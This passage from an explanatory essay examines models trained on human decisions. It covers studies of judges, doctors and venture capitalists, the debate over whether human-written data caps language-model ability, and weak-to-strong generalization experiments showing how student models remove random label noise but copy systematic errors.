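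Ludwig and Mullainathan checked some likely candidates. They asked people to rate the mugshots for signs of mental illness and poverty, and used drug arrests as a sign of addiction. After they adjusted for each, the two features still predicted rulings. These checks help, but a stranger's guess at someone's income from a photograph must be very rough, and adjusting for a rough measure of income removes only part of income's influence.

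They also ran an experiment in which volunteers played the judge. The researchers gave each invented face a random criminal record and randomly varied how well-groomed or heavy it looked. The volunteers were more likely to jail people with worse records, and also people who looked less groomed or less heavy. Because the records and looks were assigned at random, appearance must have caused the second difference. Its effect was as large as moving a defendant 4 to 6 places on a scale that ranks defendants from 1 to 100 by risk.

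This shows that such features can influence a decision like a judge's. Testing whether they influence real judges, who have experience and a person in front of them, would require an experiment in a courtroom. Some courts hold hearings by video, and Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest varying the size of the screen to see whether appearance matters less when the judge sees less of it.

### Venture capitalists and the typical founder

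*Venture capitalists* invest in young companies in return for part ownership. *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) uses French government records to compare their choices with the predictions of a model of business success, as measured by survival and by revenue five and seven years later. A second model predicts which companies venture capitalists will find attractive. According to Nanda (2025), in *Discussion of "Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices"*, the data cover more than 120,000 startups between 1998 and 2010.

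Investors funded some companies that were predictably poor and passed over others that were predictably good. They favoured founders who were men, had attended elite schools and were based in Paris. Such founders did succeed more often, but not by enough to justify the weight investors gave these traits. In slides from March 2025, Lyonnet and Stern note that venture capitalists report relying on "gut feeling" and pattern matching.

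*Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2022), an earlier version of the study, connects this to stereotypes, as the heart attack study does with chest pain. Suppose 2% of startups become great successes, and 30% of the founders behind those successes went to elite schools, compared with 10% of other founders. Elite graduates then have about a 6% chance of great success and everyone else has under 2%, so having gone to an elite school is a useful sign. But 70% of the great successes come from founders without that background, and an investor who looks only for founders who fit the stereotype will miss them.

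Outcomes are easier to observe here than in court, because a company can survive without venture capital. The funded and unfunded companies did not compete on equal terms, but that probably strengthens the finding. If investors' money and advice help, the good companies they passed over did well without that help, and the bad ones they chose did poorly despite it.

Two other problems are harder to dismiss. First, a company without venture capital may never have asked for any, in which case no investor misjudged it. Second, investors earn most of their profit from a few enormous successes, so they may be right to reject a bakery chain that would reliably survive and to fund a risky laboratory with a small chance of a huge payoff. A model that predicts survival or ordinary revenue could count both decisions as mistakes. This is another case of omitted payoff bias, and its severity depends on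 how closely the outcome the model predicts matches what investors are paid for.

Davenport's *What Predicts Venture Capital Investment and What Should?* proposes a similar comparison of two models using data on American startups.

### A decision does not reveal a belief

All these studies try to infer what people thought from what they did. Suppose three doctors each order a test for a patient with chest pain and a 5% risk. The first wrongly believes that the risk is 15%. The second knows it is 5% but fears a lawsuit. The third gives in to a worried patient. The hospital's records are the same in all three cases, so a model trained on them would be the same whatever the doctors' reasons were.

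A model predicts behaviour, but the people who build it often want to know the mental state behind that behaviour. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan call this the *inversion problem*. In one of their examples, a website's operators predict what users will click on and hope to learn what they value, although people often click without thinking. In another, a model trained on radiologists' diagnoses predicts what a radiologist would write in the moment, but its users would rather have the diagnosis the radiologist would reach on reflection.

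The limitation in that second example applies to every model of human decisions. Averaging quick diagnoses only gives the typical quick diagnosis. A model trained on the retina specialists' first impressions could not have learned what they concluded after discussing their disagreements.

The problem only partly affects the main claim of the heart attack study, because high-risk patients suffered harm after doctors failed to test them, whatever the doctors were thinking. It does affect the stereotype explanation, since fear of a lawsuit could also lead doctors to test too many people with chest pain. The missing ECGs are more revealing, because a doctor worried about a lawsuit or about the patient would have had every reason to order one. The more natural explanation is that the doctors overlooked the risk.

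Researchers can also state in advance which aims they will accept as excuses, as Rambachan's test of bail judges requires. Or they can look for evidence of the reasons in paperwork, as in the 2026 study of magistrates in Harris County. Stated reasons can be incomplete or wrong, because people often don't know what influenced them, and a judge who reacts to a defendant's face is unlikely to write that down. It would be more direct to have doctors record their estimate of each patient's risk before they order any tests. Researchers could then tell whether a doctor misjudged the risk or judged it correctly and tested anyway.

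## Language models: whether human data sets a ceiling

A language model learns by predicting text, one word or piece of a word at a time. People wrote most of that text, and nobody labeled which statements were correct. If the model could only average out the writers' mistakes, it would be an unusually reliable source of existing human knowledge but could not go beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether human data imposes this limit, partly because they define the limit differently.

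### The argument that human data runs out

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human data limits how capable models can become. David Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton helped to found *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score for the results. They accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities "to a competent level", but doubt that imitation alone can produce models that exceed people in many important fields. They write that most of the high-quality text that could improve a strong model has been used or soon will be, and that this text lacks new theorems and inventions because nobody has thought of them yet.

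Silver and Sutton also see a limit in the ratings that companies use to train assistants. An expert typically scores a model's proposal before anyone has tried it, so a model trained to earn high scores cannot discover a better strategy that the raters don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton would rather use the consequences of a proposal, which people can still report. For example, someone who has eaten a cake could say whether it was tasty, instead of an expert judging the recipe.

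Silver and Sutton's last argument is about errors shared by everyone in a period. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. Averaging over more writers from the same period would not have corrected either model. People moved past these ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think machines must do the same. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more, using a proof-checking system to determine which ones worked.

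This is a forecast about imitation and doesn't prove that imitation must fail. AlphaGo's improvement through practice, described earlier, is a cleaner comparison than AlphaProof, but it shows only that practice helped one network. It doesn't show how far a better imitator could go.

### Why predicting people can be harder than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that training on human text can reward a model for becoming more capable than the writers. He imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer could choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors, which is harder. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to manage this for large primes, but a model that could do it would predict the page better, so training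 still rewards improvement beyond the writer's level.

Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a language model predicting the text has to guess the results before seeing them. An author may spend days on a paragraph that the model must predict in a few steps.

In these cases the text records more than people's decisions, because the factors on the web page are correct and the experimental results come from the world. Learning to predict them is closer to training on outcomes than to behaviour cloning, because the writers had information that the model lacks. This gives a language model a way to outperform the people who wrote its training text without relying on averaging.

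Yudkowsky also suggests that someone who could foresee exactly which mistakes you will make might understand the subject better than you do. But if that person imitated you, they would make your mistakes. A perfect predictor likewise reproduces its writers' errors when it continues their text at a temperature of 1, whatever abilities it needed to predict them. Yudkowsky's argument and Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues can therefore both be right, because the first is about the predictor's abilities and the second is about the quality of its answers. Getting better answers from the predictor takes a further step, such as lowering the temperature or training it to give the best answer instead of the most likely one.

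Some readers objected in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a training objective can reward an ability that no real network will acquire. Another reader called it a mistake to compare the difficulty of GPT's task with that of being human, because brains also predict what comes next and never do so perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he wrote the post only to answer the claim that imitators can't learn abilities people lack. The argument is sound on that narrower reading, but it doesn't show how far training will actually get.

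### Lower temperatures on reading questions

Zhang and colleagues take the most modest position of the three, since they don't treat the removal of errors as evidence of new ideas. Skill generalisation could go further, but it worked only weakly in Abreu and colleagues' simulations.

Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary language as well as chess. They gave several models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, questions from SQuAD 2.0, a standard reading test based on Wikipedia passages. Lowering the temperature improved the scores, whether the researchers counted exact matches, overlapping words or answers that another language model judged to mean the same thing.

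The researchers compared the models' results at different temperatures but did not compare the models with the people who wrote the reference answers, so the test can't show that a model outperformed its annotators. The models had also learned from general text, which makes it hard to say who their demonstrators were.

For long answers, a low temperature only approximates a vote, because it picks the most probable next piece of text at each step, which need not lead to the most common final answer. One popular wrong route can then win, as in the earlier example of the five valid proofs. Nitarach's vote over complete solutions avoids this because it counts different routes to the same number together.

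### Weak supervisors and strong students

OpenAI researchers have tested directly whether a model can outgrow a less capable teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human teacher. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They measured success by the share of the gap recovered:

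(student − supervisor) / (large model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60% and the comparison model scores 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap between them, and a student that scores 60% has recovered none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The researchers tested them on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on chess puzzles, and on *reward modelling*, which means predicting which of an assistant's two answers people will prefer.

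| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
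| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. Burns and colleagues offer an explanation other than averaging: the large model had already acquired relevant abilities from its earlier training on text, and the supervisor's labels only had to indicate which to use. For example, a supervisor that often misjudges whether a film review is positive may still show a capable student that the task is to judge reviews.

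The researchers point out that that earlier training could make the results too optimistic. It included human writing on many of the same topics, so the student may have learned the answers from people who knew more than its supervisor. To check this, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise student networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures.

| Student network | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with correct labels | Gap recovered |
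|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Larger | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

A student can surpass its supervisor without seeing any correct labels. The larger student gained more accuracy but reached a smaller share of its potential.

No person acted as supervisor in these tests. In reward modelling, the "correct" labels were people's preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have matched a model trained on those preferences but would not necessarily judge answers better than people do.

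### Which of the supervisor's errors the student copies

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error in the labels while keeping the error rate constant. In one experiment, the supervisor answered science questions using some of the same internal features as the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student barely outperformed the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

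They then combined the two by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor whose own mistakes were easy to predict. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before they added the random errors. It had removed those errors and kept the systematic ones, as the mathematics of averaging predicts.

In an extreme version, the researchers wrote the supervisor's opinion into each question, with a sentence like "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student only had to copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

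More training can also make a student worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the examples once, because it was starting to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels. The researchers note that with unlimited data, plain training should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor. A supervisor that always gives the same answer to the same question has no random variation to average out, so lowering the temperature wouldn't help either.

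The most successful remedy was the *confidence loss*, which trains the student towards its own predictions as well as the supervisor's labels. A student that strongly predicts "yes" can then keep its answer when the label is "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, which would make sense if their own predictions were less reliable. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several methods in follow-up experiments, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

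Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Their students had never been trained to predict small models, whereas language models are trained extensively to predict people. If Yudkowsky is right that this training teaches them which errors people make, those errors will be easy to copy.

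### Theory and tests since 2023

Later mathematical work, mostly on simplified networks, supports the distinction between noise and shared error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) divides the teacher's error into variance, which depends on the accidents of its training data, and bias, which doesn't. When variance dominates, a suitable student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows. A student can also reduce bias, but only under further conditions.

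*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related result with a different analysis. It finds that the student is more likely to outperform its teacher when it approximates a kind of average teacher, with the accidental variation removed, and that a larger student can make this easier. The paper also finds that it helps if the student's predictions are more concentrated on one answer, which is consistent with the success of the confidence loss.

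Averaging doesn't explain every gain. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a student can correct for a teacher that overfitted its training data, or outperform the teacher because its inductive biases suit the task better. In a third case, the student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and already has the hard ones from earlier training. This case is closest to what Burns and colleagues think happened in their language models.

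Theory also supports the warning about too much training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) identifies conditions in which the student outperforms its teacher only if the number of teacher-labelled examples is within a certain range. Under other conditions, more labels keep helping, provided the student is large enough. The paper cites large experiments on language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

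By mid-2026, none of this had closed the gap between students with weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes the gap as persistent and warns that a weak teacher's confident errors can do the most damage on unfamiliar kinds of examples. It proposes selecting labels instead of averaging them, by using a network's internal activity to estimate which of the teacher's labels are right and then training on those.

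### Fifteen models and the same wrong answer

Taking a vote among several language models, as with a panel of experts, helps less when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, at a temperature of zero and without internet access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

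| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 75% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 was right | 98.4% |

A vote among fifteen models of average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. The actual vote scored about 14 points lower. It still beat 11 of the 15 models, so the paper's conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. Voting would be useful to someone who didn't know which model to trust, but four models did better alone, and a short test on other questions would probably have identified them.

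On some of the hardest questions, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models tended to choose a plausible specific option instead. A few other questions referred to a document that the researchers hadn't supplied, so failures on those are weak evidence about the models. The researchers didn't give the questions to ordinary lawyers, so the study can't show whether the models learned these mistakes from people.

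Nitarach reports the opposite pattern for repeated attempts by one model at mathematics problems, with wrong answers scattered over many values. That is plausible when the answer can be any of a large set of whole numbers. But the paper's main evidence, 19 negative estimates of the correlation between attempts, is an artifact of the formula. The formula compares the votes on a single problem with their own average, so any mix of right and wrong answers among N attempts gives −1/(N−1), which is −0.143 for eight attempts.

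### What the mathematical results of 2026 can settle

If "ceiling" means the best that any person has done, AI systems that started from human data have passed it by solving mathematical problems that no person had solved. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

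Developers train these systems with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check a proof. The results therefore fit Silver and Sutton's expectation that machines would surpass people by learning from experience. They don't show how much of the ability came from predicting text, and they can't show that prediction alone would have fallen short.

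Checking can also help without any further training. Suppose a model that has only learned to predict text produces a valid proof once in every 1,000 attempts. A vote would never select that proof, because it picks the most common answer, but a program that checks 5,000 attempts would find at least one valid proof more than 99% of the time. In the Colombian test, a perfect checker could raise accuracy from 84.3% to 98.4%, but nobody has such a checker for law.

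To isolate the effect of imitation, researchers would have to train a model only to predict text written before a certain date, then ask it to prove theorems first proved after that date. They would also have to report how often it succeeded without a checker.

### Collecting human labels and preferences

Anyone who trains a model on human judgments has to decide which judgments to record. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that people's snap decisions are more prejudiced than their considered ones, so a model trained on quick choices is a poor guide to what people want. In their laboratory experiment, more automatic behaviour led to more biased algorithms. They also examined two of Facebook's systems in the United States and India. The News Feed, which learns from fast scrolling and clicking, favoured posts from friends in the user's own group. They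 detected no such bias in the system that suggests new friends, where users choose more deliberately. The two systems differ in other ways, so the experiment is better evidence for their argument.

Preference data often comes from raters who compare many answers quickly. Collecting more quick comparisons would measure the same bias more precisely without reducing it. Giving raters more time and tools to check the facts changes what the model learns to predict. For computer programs and arithmetic, running the program or checking the calculation is better still.

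A model can easily copy raters' mistakes if small clues in its input predict them. When Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, the student model learned those errors much faster than it learned a weak model's errors. Raters who tend to prefer longer answers could produce a pattern just as easy to learn. If the text the model reads included a rater's own opinion, the rater's mistakes would be even easier to copy.

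A few reliable labels can help a lot. Burns and colleagues compared several ways of combining a supervisor's labels with correct ones. In the methods that needed less compute, they kept the network fixed and used the correct labels only to fit a weighted sum of its internal activations.

| How they used the labels | Average accuracy on language questions |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum fitted to correct labels | 72% |
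| Whole network trained on the supervisor's labels, then a weighted sum fitted to correct labels | 78% |
| Whole network trained on correct labels | 82% |

Training on the flawed labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the network. A team could therefore collect many cheap labels and spend the rest of its budget on a smaller, carefully checked set, which it could also use to decide when to stop training.

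Labels for the cases people find easy may not teach a model to handle the cases where people need its help, so the checked cases need to include difficult ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct answers, the models did no better on the hardest puzzles than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language questions, training on easy examples often worked well for large models.

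The choice of raters also matters. By the effective-sample formula, a hundred people who share a misconception may be worth only a few independent raters, and the same applies to language models used as raters. Fifteen models that choose the same wrong option are a poor substitute for raters from another profession or a direct test. Recording who gave each label at least lets researchers look for such patterns later, as Guan and colleagues did with eye doctors.
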